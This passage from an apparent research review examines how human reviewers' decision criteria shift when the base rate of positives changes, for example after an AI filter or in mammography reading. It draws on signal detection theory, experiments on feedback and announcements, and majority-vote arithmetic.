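After blue dots became rarer, people called fewer dots blue when they received feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. To apply signal detection theory, Lyu and colleagues split the spectrum at its midpoint and counted "blue" answers as hits on one side and false alarms on the other. Sensitivity (d′) stayed largely the same, while the criterion (c) became stricter with feedback and more lenient without it. The odds of a blue dot had fallen ninefold in both conditions, so a stricter criterion was the right adjustment, and the same people made it only when they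 had feedback.

After the drop, however, people who received feedback sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue. They also answered about 30 milliseconds faster than before, so some of these misses may have come from haste. Other changes to the task, such as using red and green dots, adding texture or asking for a key press only for targets, did not reverse the direction of the shift.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. The rounded shapes, which they called "Boubas", were the positives. With feedback, people again became stricter when positives became rare. Without feedback, people became more lenient if they started with that condition, but not if they had already done the task with feedback. Those who had done so began the second part with the strict criterion they had acquired in the first and kept it when positives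 became rare.

In the colour experiment, people also carried over some strictness, but the lenient shift still appeared. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar carry-over in a large online study of skin lesions, where people who had judged a set with few positives and received feedback were stricter on the next set. A reviewer who trains with feedback on unfiltered cases, few of them positive, might therefore apply too strict a criterion to an enriched queue.

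### A weaker reversal in search and medical images

In visual search, feedback seems to change the size of the shift more often than its direction. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every answer increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by 0.97 between-participant standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86).

A conference abstract by Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reports experiments in which people looked for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 participants in a separate experiment without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but made more false alarms when targets were rare.

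Cox attributes the extra false alarms to a more lenient criterion. A change in criterion alone should also have reduced the misses, so either the experiment could not detect a small reduction or people became somewhat worse at telling the letters apart. The two groups also took part in different experiments, so the comparison is less secure than one within the same people.

In studies of medical images, reviewers without feedback did not appear to adjust their criterion. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20% without warning. Both groups became stricter with feedback. Among those who started without it, c went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices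 and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals, and neither change was statistically reliable. The skin-lesion study also found only a slight lenient shift without feedback, which could have been due to chance.

In their review of earlier experiments, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that the reversal occurs most reliably when people have no feedback, do not know the base rate and lack a clear standard for what counts as positive. When people know that positives are rare, they can become stricter even without feedback. By this account, a moderator who judges whether a post is harassment is more likely to show the reversal than a screener looking for guns, because harassment is harder to define.

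### The same documents in different company

Two studies of document review found the same pattern in work that resembles a real queue. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. They placed the same documents in different sets. Some sets contained documents drawn at random or documents that a classifier was unsure about, and others contained documents that the classifier rated as likely to be relevant.

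Assessors judged 54% of the shared documents relevant in the random and uncertain sets, but only 42% in the sets of likely relevant documents. The difference was highly significant and held under several definitions of which documents were truly relevant. If half of the shared documents were relevant, the difference corresponds to a criterion 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations stricter in the likely relevant sets, depending on d′ (how well the assessors could tell relevant documents from the rest), for any d′ up to 2.

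Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, had already found that people judge relevance differently depending on the precision of search results (the share that are relevant). According to Roegiest and Cormack's summary, people were more likely to call a document relevant in a low-precision list than in a high-precision one. Smucker and Jethani point out that this can cancel part of the expected benefit of a more precise search engine.

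These studies come close to the test recommended earlier for real queues, because the shared documents rule out the apparent shift that a filter causes by removing easy cases. Their weakness is that the accompanying documents differed in more than the base rate. A classifier's top-ranked documents include many near misses, which are irrelevant documents on a similar subject. Even if the base rate had no effect, reading these near misses could teach an assessor to draw finer distinctions or make a borderline document look poor by comparison.

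### Deferred galaxies

The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues avoids that difficulty because every group saw images from the same two pools. The 226 participants knew that an AI model had left the 150 images for a person to decide, but not how many showed smooth galaxies. They saw six examples of each class beforehand, got no feedback, and could win a bonus for accuracy.

People were worst at whichever class was common in their set. The following table treats smooth galaxies as the positive class. The 65% and 78% for non-smooth images follow from each group's overall accuracy, and the last three columns are calculated from the accuracies. The best c assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, as they were for anyone trying to win the bonus.

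| Smooth images in the set | Smooth images correct | Non-smooth images correct | d′ | Observed c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 1.19 | −0.21 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 1.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 1.39 | 0.39 | −1.59 |

The criterion moved the wrong way: people needed the most evidence to call a galaxy smooth when nearly all the galaxies were smooth, and the least when hardly any were. From the group with the fewest smooth galaxies to the group with the most, the odds of a smooth galaxy rose 81-fold, so ln β should have fallen by 4.39. Instead it rose by 0.79, about −18% of the optimal shift. These figures are estimates from group averages, and one of the underlying comparisons, between the 10% and 50% groups on smooth images, was not statistically reliable by itself.

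As a result, participants in both unbalanced groups were right only about 65% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had given the more common answer to every image, and about 91% of the time if they had used the best criterion for their d′.

The same tendency could increase losses in screening. In the main example, the strong filter lowers the best criterion from 0.34 to −0.78. A reviewer who moved 18% of that distance in the wrong direction would end at 0.54 and lose about 1,470 units per 1,000 cases in the queue, compared with 1,200 for a reviewer who ignored the filter and 540 at the best criterion.

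### Keeping the rate of positive calls steady

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor their own answers and try to behave consistently. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, close to the values in the shape experiment, might start with c = 0 when half of the cases are positive. This reviewer calls half of the cases positive and makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If the base rate drops to 10% and the cutoff stays the same, the reviewer calls 18% of cases positive, and nine in ten errors are false alarms.

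Without feedback, reviewers can notice only that they are making positive calls less often. They may conclude that they have become too strict and relax their criterion to compensate. With feedback, they see their false alarms accumulate and tighten the criterion. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check IDs, similarly describes a person's own unbalanced answers as a form of implicit feedback.

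To make misses and false alarms equally frequent again, the reviewer would have to raise c to 0.63, which is 72% of the best shift. This is the same as probability matching, because a reviewer who makes as many misses as false alarms calls as many cases positive as there are positives. To call half of the cases positive again, the reviewer would have to lower c to −1.11, and four in five positive calls would then be wrong.

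The galaxy results fit a partial correction of this kind. The true share of smooth galaxies ranged from 10% to 90%, but the share of "smooth" answers ranged only from 39% to 57%. If every group had used the balanced group's criterion, that share would have ranged from 27% to 67%.

The blood-cell results are mixed. Novices had a d′ of only about 0.7, so with a fixed criterion their rate of positive calls would hardly have changed when the base rate dropped. A criterion shift of about −0.23 would have restored it. The observed shift of −0.13, in a group of 13, is compatible with both that figure and no shift. The professionals had a d′ of about 1.6 and would have needed a shift of about −0.6. Their criterion shifted by only −0.06, so they do not seem to have kept their rate of positive calls steady.

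### Comparing each case with recent ones

Levari and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which people judge each item relative to those they have seen recently. When most of the recent dots are purple, a bluish-purple dot is one of the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, connect this idea with range-frequency theory, which holds that a judgement depends on where an item falls between the recent extremes and how it ranks among recent items. If this comparison is automatic, that would explain why neither warnings nor money prevented the shift.

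People may shift their criterion because they judge each item relative to the others they see. The best support comes from a 2022 experiment by Levari, which Albrecht and Spektor describe. Levari extended the range of the category that was becoming rare, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the shift shrank or disappeared. An account based only on the number of positive calls does not predict this.

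Other findings are harder for the comparison account to explain. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which people widened their body-size categories for women but not for men, although an automatic comparison should work the same way for both. The extra false alarms in Cox's letter search are also puzzling, since making Ts rare does not obviously make an L look more like a T.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network came to favour the common category, the opposite of what people do without feedback. They infer that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the effect seen in people. But the network learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, so its behaviour matches that of the participants who received feedback in Lyu and colleagues' study.

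### Expecting a balanced set of answers

Pesenti and colleagues attribute their result to a "test-taker's effect". Students who guess on a multiple-choice test tend to expect the correct answers to be spread evenly, so a long run of the same answer makes them suspicious. People classifying galaxies may likewise have thought that another "smooth" could not be right after so many. The six examples of each class could have encouraged them to expect equal numbers. Accuracy stayed the same across the three blocks of 50 images, so the bias must have appeared early.

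Pesenti and colleagues also looked at the trials on which people switched from one answer to the other. In the unbalanced groups, these switches were less often correct after a long run of identical answers, while the balanced group showed no such decline. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and not conclusive.

The pattern would also appear if people paid no attention to runs. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the change that ends it is usually to "non-smooth". That answer is mostly wrong in this group because few galaxies are non-smooth. If each participant had a fixed criterion and gave the answers in the table above, each independent of the last, changes of answer would be correct about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, accuracy would hardly vary with run length.

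The carry-over after feedback is also evidence against the idea that reviewers always expect equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who had just finished a block with feedback, where blast cells were rare at the end, moved to a block with 50% blast cells and no feedback. Their criterion was 0.83 for the first 60 images and 0.91 for the last 60. With a criterion that strict and a low d′, they called only about a fifth of the cells positive. If they had expected equal numbers of both answers, they should have relaxed their criterion, but they kept to the rate they had learned.

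### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The right remedy depends on the explanation. Telling reviewers the base rate should correct a false expectation that positive and negative cases are equally common, but it may do little if they automatically compare each case with recent ones. Reviewers who do this might need fixed reference examples.

One useful experiment would give people no feedback and raise the base rate from 10% to 50%. People who try to keep their usual rate of positive calls should start near the neutral criterion and become strict after the rise, while people who expect a balanced set should start out lenient and move towards neutral. Levari and colleagues used a similar schedule when they made blue dots more common, but the change they reported fits both predictions. The starting and final values of c would be needed to tell them apart.

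Researchers could test the comparison account by having people look at a long series of clear negatives without answering, then judge some ambiguous cases. If comparison with recent cases causes the shift, looking at the negatives should be enough to make people more lenient. If people are instead trying to keep their rate of positive calls steady, looking should have no effect, because they have made no calls.

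Pesenti and colleagues could look for the test-taker's effect in their existing data. Each participant saw the images in a different random order, so the same galaxy sometimes followed a long run of "smooth" answers and sometimes did not. If people expect the answers to balance out, they should be less likely to call that galaxy smooth after such a run. The analysis would have to control for how smooth the preceding galaxies looked, since comparing the galaxy with them could also make people less likely to call it smooth.

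## Whether and how fast reviewers learn a new base rate

Reviewers can learn a queue's base rate from an announcement, from feedback on their past decisions, or from the cases themselves. An announcement gives them the rate before the first case. With only feedback or the cases, they learn it gradually, and even a perfect learner would need time because positives are so scarce in most screening queues.

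Suppose the strong filter from the main example starts running and raises the base rate from 1% to 8.8%, or stops running and lowers it back to 1%. The reviewer knows the base rate is one of these two figures, but not which. The table shows about how many cases it takes before the evidence favours the true figure by 20 to 1 on average.

| What the reviewer learns from each case | Filter switched on | Filter switched off |
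|---|---|---|
| Whether it was positive, from feedback | 26 | 51 |
| How suspicious it looks, with d′ = 2 | 110 | 155 |
| Only the reviewer's own call | 230 | 260 |

Reviewers need several times as many cases to learn a new base rate without feedback as with it, because most suspicious-looking cases are negatives. They also take longer to detect a fall in the base rate than a rise, because they can detect a rise from a few confirmed positives but a fall only from a long absence of positives.

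The figures in the last two rows are optimistic because they assume that the reviewer knows exactly how the evidence is distributed in each class, or knows their own hit and false-alarm rates at a fixed criterion of 0.34.

### Learning from feedback

Norton and colleagues published the most detailed study of how people follow a changing base rate in 2019. Eleven people, including one of the researchers, sorted tilted ellipses into categories A and B. The tilts in each category followed a normal distribution, and the researchers set the two means far enough apart to give a d′ of about 1.5.

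After 200 practice trials with equal numbers of both categories, participants did 800 test trials. The share of category A was 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80%, and it switched to another of these values every 80 to 120 trials. Participants knew that the share might change, but not when or by how much. After every answer, they learned which category the ellipse belonged to.

Participants also did a second version of the task, in which they rotated a line to mark their cutoff before each ellipse appeared. Experimenters usually have to infer the criterion from many answers, but in this version they could see it on every trial.

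Norton and colleagues compared the results with an ideal observer who knows how the experiment works but not when the jumps occur. After each trial, this observer updates the probability of every possible time since the last jump and of every possible share of category A. It then averages over these possibilities to predict the next ellipse, and uses that prediction to set the criterion. The observer's criterion moves soon after a jump and then settles.

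The rival models were simpler. One kept the criterion fixed, and another moved it only after errors. Exponential averaging keeps a running estimate p̂ of the share and corrects it a little after every case:

new p̂ = old p̂ + α × (outcome − old p̂)

The outcome is 1 for category A and 0 for category B. The learning rate α determines how quickly old cases lose their influence. A further version of this model pulls the estimate towards 50% before using it to set the criterion:

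share used = w × p̂ + (1 − w) × 0.5

This last model fitted best in both versions of the task. A much more flexible Bayesian model, which allowed for several false beliefs about the experiment, fitted equally well, but Norton and colleagues preferred the simpler one. The fixed-criterion model was not the best fit for any participant, so everyone adjusted to some extent.

The average learning rate was 0.17 when people classified ellipses and 0.22 when they set the line. At these rates, the running estimate moves halfway to a new share in three or four trials and 90% of the way in 10 to 13. The weight w was 0.58 for classifying and 0.74 for setting the line.

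The next table applies the classification values to a jump in the share of category A, the positive class, from 20% to 80%. It shows the average estimate of that share over time and the criterion it implies at d′ = 1.5. The best criterion is 0.92 before the jump and −0.92 after it.

| Trials since the jump | Running estimate | Share used | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 56% | 54% | −0.10 |
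| 10 | 71% | 62% | −0.33 |
| 20 | 79% | 67% | −0.46 |
| Many | 80% | 67% | −0.48 |

This learner has almost finished adjusting after 20 trials but has made only about half of the optimal shift.

The learner's criterion also keeps moving when the share is constant. With α = 0.17 and a constant share of 80%, the running estimate varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Participants' lines similarly moved with the most recent ellipses, even when the share had stayed the same for dozens of trials.

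### Why estimates of the speed differ

Searchers seem to adjust more slowly. In one experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered the share of bags containing a target from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it back to 100% over the next 500. Searchers' criterion, errors and time to answer "no" all lagged behind the base rate, so their criterion at a given base rate differed between the fall and the rise. From this lag, Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that people judge the base rate over about four dozen trials.

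A simple average over the last 48 trials would have lagged behind the true base rate by about 24 trials, during which the rate changed by roughly 5 percentage points. With the learning rate of 0.17 from the ellipse task, the lag would have been about five trials, or 1 percentage point. Wolfe and Van Wert measured performance over blocks of 50 trials, so they could hardly have detected such a short lag.

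*The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) also reports evidence for slow learning. Fifteen people searched simulated luggage for guns and knives, and the number of targets in the last 10 bags did not reliably affect how long they searched before saying "no". A larger dataset, from 20 people who each did 600 trials of a search for a T among Ls, showed a small effect. Each additional target in the last 10 displays made the next unsuccessful search about 28 milliseconds longer.

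The disagreement may come partly from the models. When Norton and colleagues fitted exponential averaging without the pull towards 50%, the learning rate for classifying ellipses was only 0.04. An estimate with that rate is about as steady as a plain average over the last 49 trials, which is almost exactly Wolfe and Van Wert's figure. A model without the pull can explain small criterion shifts only by slow learning, while a model with it also allows for people learning quickly but not fully using what they learn. The model with the pull fitted better, but the estimated speed depends strongly on which model is used.

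People may also change their learning rate as they go. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, had 96 people watch a series of blue and yellow circles and use a slider to continuously report the probability of blue. The probability jumped at random times. Participants' estimates correlated at 0.80 with the best possible ones. After a jump, they gave new observations more weight, and the increase was still detectable at the eighth observation. This closely resembled the behavior of an ideal learner, who learns quickly when the old estimate is doubtful and slowly when it seems reliable.

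That task had no ambiguous cases, since everyone could see whether a circle was blue. It suggests people can follow a changing probability well if they know the outcomes. A reviewer with prompt and accurate feedback might do the same, at least when positives are common enough that the reviewer sees many positives as well as many negatives.

### Knowing the base rate and using it

Ishibashi and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the base rate after each block of 300 bags. Participants had received feedback on every bag, but nobody had told them the rate. Their average estimates were 7%, 55% and 92%, close to the true values of 6%, 50% and 94%.

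Yet their criterion fell only from 0.6 at the lowest base rate to −0.3 at the highest, with a d′ of 3.6 at both. This is about 59% of the optimal shift for the true base rates, and still only about 64% of the optimal shift for the rates they estimated. They had learned the base rates, so not knowing them can explain very little of the shortfall.

The ellipse experiment supports this distinction between knowing the base rate and using it. People acted as if the share were closer to 50% when they classified ellipses than when they set a line, although the feedback was equally informative in both tasks. Norton and colleagues point out that distorted probabilities should have affected both tasks alike. They suggest that probability matching might explain why people under-shifted more in classification, since setting a line doesn't involve choosing between two answers. Alternatively, the practice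 trials, which resembled the classification task and had equal shares, may have created a habit of expecting 50%.

If practice did create that habit, reviewers might be drawn towards whatever mix of cases they trained on. The experiment cannot test this, because all its participants practised at 50%.

### Whether people learn from errors or from outcomes

Reviewers can learn from feedback how common positives are and which mistakes they are making. A reviewer could adjust their criterion from the mistakes alone, becoming more willing to call a case positive after a miss and less willing after a false alarm, without estimating the base rate.

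*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) describes searchers as trying to equalise misses and false alarms. When false feedback made participants believe they had missed more targets, they became more lenient, finding more of the real targets but also making more false alarms.

This result fits learning from errors, but it also fits learning from outcomes, because a person who is told they missed a target also learns that a target was present. False reports of misses therefore raise the apparent base rate. In the ellipse task, where people were told the correct category after every answer, the model that learned only from errors did not fit any participant best.

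The difference matters when feedback is incomplete. A reviewer who hears only about false alarms, for example because a second reader checks every positive call, gets repeated reasons to become stricter and none to become more lenient. That reviewer might keep getting stricter even after the filter has made positives more common.

### When the filter changes how the cases look

A filter that removes easy negatives changes what the cases in the queue look like as well as the base rate. Norton and colleagues (2017) studied how people learn what typical members of two categories of ellipses look like. The two categories were equally common throughout, but their average tilts were new in each block. The averages stayed fixed within a block in one experiment and drifted from trial to trial in another.

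The best criterion lay halfway between the two category averages. In the experiment with fixed averages, the model that fit best overall assumed that people estimate each average from recent examples and give the latest ones the most weight. It fit best or tied for best for eight of ten participants when they classified ellipses and for six of ten when they set a line. An ideal learner would have weighted old and new examples equally, since the categories were not changing.

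This habit could mislead a reviewer when the filter uses the same evidence as the reviewer. In the earlier example, such a filter discards every case below the midpoint, which leaves the best cutoff unchanged. But it raises the average evidence in the queue from −1 to 0.53 for negatives and from 1 to 1.29 for positives, so the point halfway between the two averages rises from 0 to 0.91. A reviewer who set the cutoff based on that point would become far too strict.

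Norton and colleagues did not test filtered categories, and a reviewer with long experience may have a more stable idea of a typical negative. Still, the calculation shows that feedback does not guarantee a shift in the right direction if people learn the wrong thing from it.

### Announcements

Announcing a base rate can shift the criterion immediately. In the touch experiment, announcing the probability before every trial shifted the criterion as much as announcing it once every 12 trials.

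In *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021), Trueblood and colleagues studied base-rate announcements in a task closer to medical review. Students looked for blast cells, as in the blood-cell experiment described earlier. They practised with feedback, then worked without it. Before each block, they read what share of the images showed blast cells.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from experiments in which students looked for blast cells in images. In one, 39 students worked through 21 blocks of 48 images, with blast-cell shares of 25%, 50% and 75% in random order. In another, 57 students did two blocks of 80 images at 50%, followed by 12 blocks at either 10% or 90%. As the share of blast cells fell, misses rose and false alarms fell, so the students moved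 their criterion in the right direction without feedback. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blast cells.

That figure may not mean that people shifted their criterion too far. If both errors are equally bad and the base rate is 10%, the best criterion for a person with a d′ of 2 misses 54% of positives, and a lower d′ raises that share. Missing half of the blast cells could therefore be sensible for anyone trying to be right as often as possible, though it would be unacceptable in a clinic.

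Experienced people also responded to announcements. Trueblood (2022) describes a further experiment with 19 medical laboratory workers at base rates of 50% and 90%. According to Lyu and colleagues, who summarise the results in their own study of blood cells, novices were more likely to start each decision leaning towards the common answer, while experts were more likely to change how they weighed the evidence as they looked. Both strategies shift the measured criterion, and researchers using signal detection theory cannot tell them apart without response times.

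### Why majority votes did not help

Organisations often ask several people to judge the same case and take the majority view. To test whether this reduces errors, Epping and colleagues randomly drew seven students' judgements of each image and took the majority vote, repeating the process 100 times. Majority voting reduced both misses and false alarms in almost every condition. However, as the number of voters grew, misses increased at a base rate of 10%, and false alarms increased at a base rate of 90%.

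The explanation is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every image is equally hard and each voter is right about a blast cell with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person misses a blast cell with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote misses more often than one person when p is above one half and less often when p is below it. If each person missed 25% of blast cells, a majority of seven would miss 7%. At the observed miss rate of 51.1%, it would miss about 52%.

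Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most reviewers share because they have all adopted the same strict criterion. If an organisation tells all its reviewers that the base rate is low, second and third opinions may therefore recover few of the missed positives.

### Cues before each search

In visual search, information about the next display has had a smaller effect. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, Lau and Huang (2010) told people that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another a 10% chance. The colour affected how long people searched before saying "no", but how often they missed targets depended on the block's overall base rate, even in experiments where the colours were always accurate.

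Ishibashi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 15 people and simulated luggage. In blocks where 20% of the bags contained a target, one symbol appeared before bags with a 50% chance of a target and another before bags with a 6% chance. Participants had to learn what the symbols meant and did fairly well, estimating the chances at 46% and 13%. They stopped searching sooner after the 6% symbol. Their miss rate did not differ reliably between the two symbols, but their false alarm rate was lower after the 6% symbol (1%, compared with 2.4%).

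The experiment was not very sensitive to changes in the miss rate, because each participant saw only about 12 targets after the 6% symbol, or 180 across the whole group. In the same researchers' other luggage experiment, people missed 15% of targets when the base rate was 6%, and 6% of targets when it was 50%. A difference that large would probably have shown up here, but one half as large could easily have gone undetected.

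Feedback may explain the contrast with the blood cells. Students classifying cells received no feedback, so they had none to weigh against the announcement. Searchers received feedback on every bag, and their experience of the whole block may have outweighed the symbol. Timing may also matter, because an announcement for a block of 80 images leaves reviewers time to settle into a criterion, while a symbol can change with every bag. But timing alone can't explain the contrast, since people judging touches and dots did respond to information that changed between trials.

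Search itself may be another reason. A person who reads that a target is likely can search for longer and still fail to recognise it. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that expectations may affect the threshold for quitting more than the criterion for judging each item.

A queue in which software labels some cases as higher risk is more like these cue experiments than like an announcement about the whole queue. The labels may affect how long reviewers look without much affecting what they find.

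### The run of cases alone

Without an announcement or feedback, reviewers have only their own impressions, and few positive calls can mean either that positives are rare or that the criterion is too strict. Confidence could help to distinguish the two, because most cases should look clearly negative if positives are rare, whereas many should seem doubtful if the reviewer is too strict. Norton and colleagues cite a study by Zylberberg and colleagues in which people judged the direction of moving dots and learned the probability of each direction from their own confidence, without explicit feedback. But the probability changed only between blocks, so participants could guess when to expect a change. Reviewers get no such signal of a filter update unless the organisation announces it.

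Most of the other evidence suggests that people learn little about a new base rate without feedback. In the skin-lesion study *How one block of trials influences the next*, the average criterion without feedback was 0.34 when half of the lesions were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were.

A learning process could also move the criterion in the wrong direction. Norton and colleagues describe a theory by Lages and Treisman in which, without feedback, the criterion drifts towards the average of recent cases. When positives become more common, that average rises, so the reviewer becomes stricter. In the main example, the strong filter raises the average by only 0.16 if its evidence is independent of the reviewer's. If the filter instead discards every case below the midpoint of the reviewer's own evidence, the average rises by 1.54. A reviewer whose criterion followed even a third of that rise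 would become noticeably stricter.

### Carry-over from one queue to the next

Reviewers usually bring habits from the last queue to a new one. The skin-lesion study measured these habits on a large scale, using a phone app on which people compete to label medical images. In the study, 630 participants completed at least one block of 80 lesions. Each block had either 20% or 50% melanomas, with or without feedback, and the app did not show which kind it was. Participants could do several blocks a day for six days, which gave 2,080 usable pairs of successive blocks.

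People were stricter after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and more lenient after one with feedback and many, whatever the type of the next block. The shifts were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations of the measurements. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next block. People apparently carry over a criterion they have learned from feedback, but without feedback they learn too little to carry anything over.

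The influence was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. It also did not depend reliably on the delay between blocks, which ranged from almost nothing to several days. Medical expertise made no difference either, though few participants were experienced doctors.

This persistence is hard to explain with a running average over about five cases, because the old cases would lose nearly all their weight within 20 images of a new block with feedback. People may keep a separate, longer-lasting expectation. Norton and colleagues propose a similar combination of a quickly changing estimate and a stable expectation, although the stable expectation in their model is always 50%.

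Carry-over can also occur between queues that a person handles at the same time. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, mixed trials from two searches. Targets appeared in 50% of the displays in one search and in 10%, 50% or 90% in the other. The other search's base rate affected performance in the 50% search only when the items in the two searches looked alike.

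A radiologist who alternates between filtered and unfiltered mammograms might therefore use a criterion between the ones that suit each queue. A radiologist who alternates between mammograms and chest X-rays would probably find it easier to keep the two criteria separate.

### A filter retuned without notice

When an organisation retunes its filter without telling reviewers, those who get no feedback will probably keep their old criterion. In the closest laboratory parallel, the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, novices kept the strict criterion they had learned from feedback even after blast cells became more common.

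In the main example, failing to notice the strong filter more than doubles the reviewer's loss. If the organisation switches the filter off and the reviewer keeps the lenient criterion of −0.78, the loss is also about twice as large as it could be, at about 430 units per 1,000 cases instead of 215. The reviewer makes about 410 false alarms per 1,000 cases instead of 90, but without feedback cannot tell that they are false alarms.

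With prompt feedback, reviewers should start adjusting their criterion, but the speeds measured in the laboratory may not apply to screening. At a base rate of 8.8%, about one case in 11 is positive. A running estimate of the base rate with a learning rate of 0.17 would jump by more than 15 percentage points after each positive and lose most of that rise before the next one, so it would mostly reflect how recently the reviewer had seen a positive.

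The pull towards 50% would also have a much larger effect when positives are rare. Depending on which weights from the ellipse task are used, a reviewer would treat base rates of 1% and 8.8% as 22% and 26%, or as 14% and 19%, and would make only 11% to 19% of the optimal shift. Reviewers would probably shift more than this. For a fall from 50% to 2%, the same weights predict 32% to 46% of the optimal shift, but Fleck and Mitroff's searchers, who knew whether targets would be frequent, made about 75%.

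Feedback in practice is often slower and less complete than in these experiments. A radiologist may learn that a patient had cancer months after reading the scan, when the filter has already changed again. That feedback reflects the earlier base rate, so learning from it could move the radiologist's criterion away from the current optimum.

Small updates are harder still to detect. If an update raises the odds of a positive by a quarter from a base rate of 1%, even a reviewer with perfect feedback would need about 10,000 cases before the evidence favoured the new rate over the old by 20 to 1. At d′ = 2 the best criterion moves by only 0.11, so missing one such update has almost no effect on the reviewer's performance. But ten updates in the same direction raise the odds about ninefold, nearly as much as the strong filter does, although no single update gave the reviewer a noticeable reason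 to adjust.

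## Evidence from medical reading and AI-assisted work

Radiologists who read a filtered queue have years of practice on cases where positives are rare. Changes in their criterion are harder to measure than changes in laboratory participants' criterion, because nobody in a clinic knows straight away which patients are ill. Most studies of AI-assisted reading report only outcomes, such as how many patients doctors recalled for further tests and how many of those had the disease. One mammography study allows a direct calculation of the criterion.

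### Mammograms with cancer in every second exam

The images came from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. The researchers randomly chose 379 women who had a breast cancer diagnosis within two years of the exam and 379 who stayed healthy. They also had the original screening decision for each exam. Two radiologists had made that decision, with a consensus discussion if either saw something suspicious.

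Three experienced breast radiologists then repeated the procedure on the mixed set. Nobody told them what share of the women had cancer. Six weeks later they read the exams again, this time with an AI program that gave each exam a score from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the counts.

| Reading of the same 758 exams | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c | ln β |
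|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 of 379 (61%) | 6 of 379 (2%) | 2.43 | 0.93 | 2.27 |
| Mixed set, without AI | 307 of 379 (81%) | 124 of 379 (33%) | 1.33 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Mixed set, with AI | 284 of 379 (75%) | 53 of 379 (14%) | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Without AI, the radiologists found more of the cancers and recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. Their criterion was 1.15 standard deviations more lenient than in the original reading, and ln β was 2.55 lower. These values are for the team's final decision after consensus discussion, so an individual radiologist's criterion may have differed.

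*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.0 detected cancers per 1,000 women under standard double reading in southwest Sweden. If this is the base rate in ordinary screening, raising prevalence from 0.5% to 50% multiplies the odds of cancer by 199, so the optimal ln β falls by 5.29. The radiologists' ln β fell by 48% of that amount.

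The figure is uncertain. Screening misses some cancers, so the true base rate is higher than 0.5%. If radiologists find 61% of all cancers, the base rate is about 0.8% and the share rises to 53%. The original readers made only six false alarms, and sampling error in that number alone could put the share between about 36% and 65%.

Routine results from elsewhere lead to a similar estimate. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that double reading in southern Denmark had a hit rate of 73.9% and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, again counting cancers that appeared within two years. If the original Swedish readers had had the same rates, the share would be 41%.

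### Other reasons for the shift

The radiologists in the study had less information than the ones who originally read the exams. They did not know about earlier biopsies or any symptoms the woman had reported, as the original readers did, and they could not compare the images with her previous mammograms. Without that comparison, it's harder to dismiss a harmless spot that has looked the same for years.

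The way cancers were counted also favored the original readers. If they recalled a woman with cancer, follow-up tests revealed it, but if they did not, she counted as a cancer case only if the disease was found within two years. Some slow-growing cancers they missed may therefore count as healthy exams, which makes the original readers look more accurate than they were.

These differences may explain why d′ fell from 2.43 to 1.33, which makes the shift harder to estimate. If the study's radiologists would also have used a c of 0.93 in ordinary screening with such sparse information, their ln β would have started at 1.24 instead of 2.27, and they would have made only 29% of the optimal shift.

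However, some of the fall in d′ may be an artefact. Cancers range from large tumours to changes that nobody could have seen at the time, so the evidence probably varies more among cancers than among healthy exams. If its standard deviation were almost three times as large for cancers, a single pair of normal distributions would fit both readings without any loss of ability, and the estimate of 48% would hold. A ratio that large is extreme, so some of the fall probably reflects a real loss of ability.

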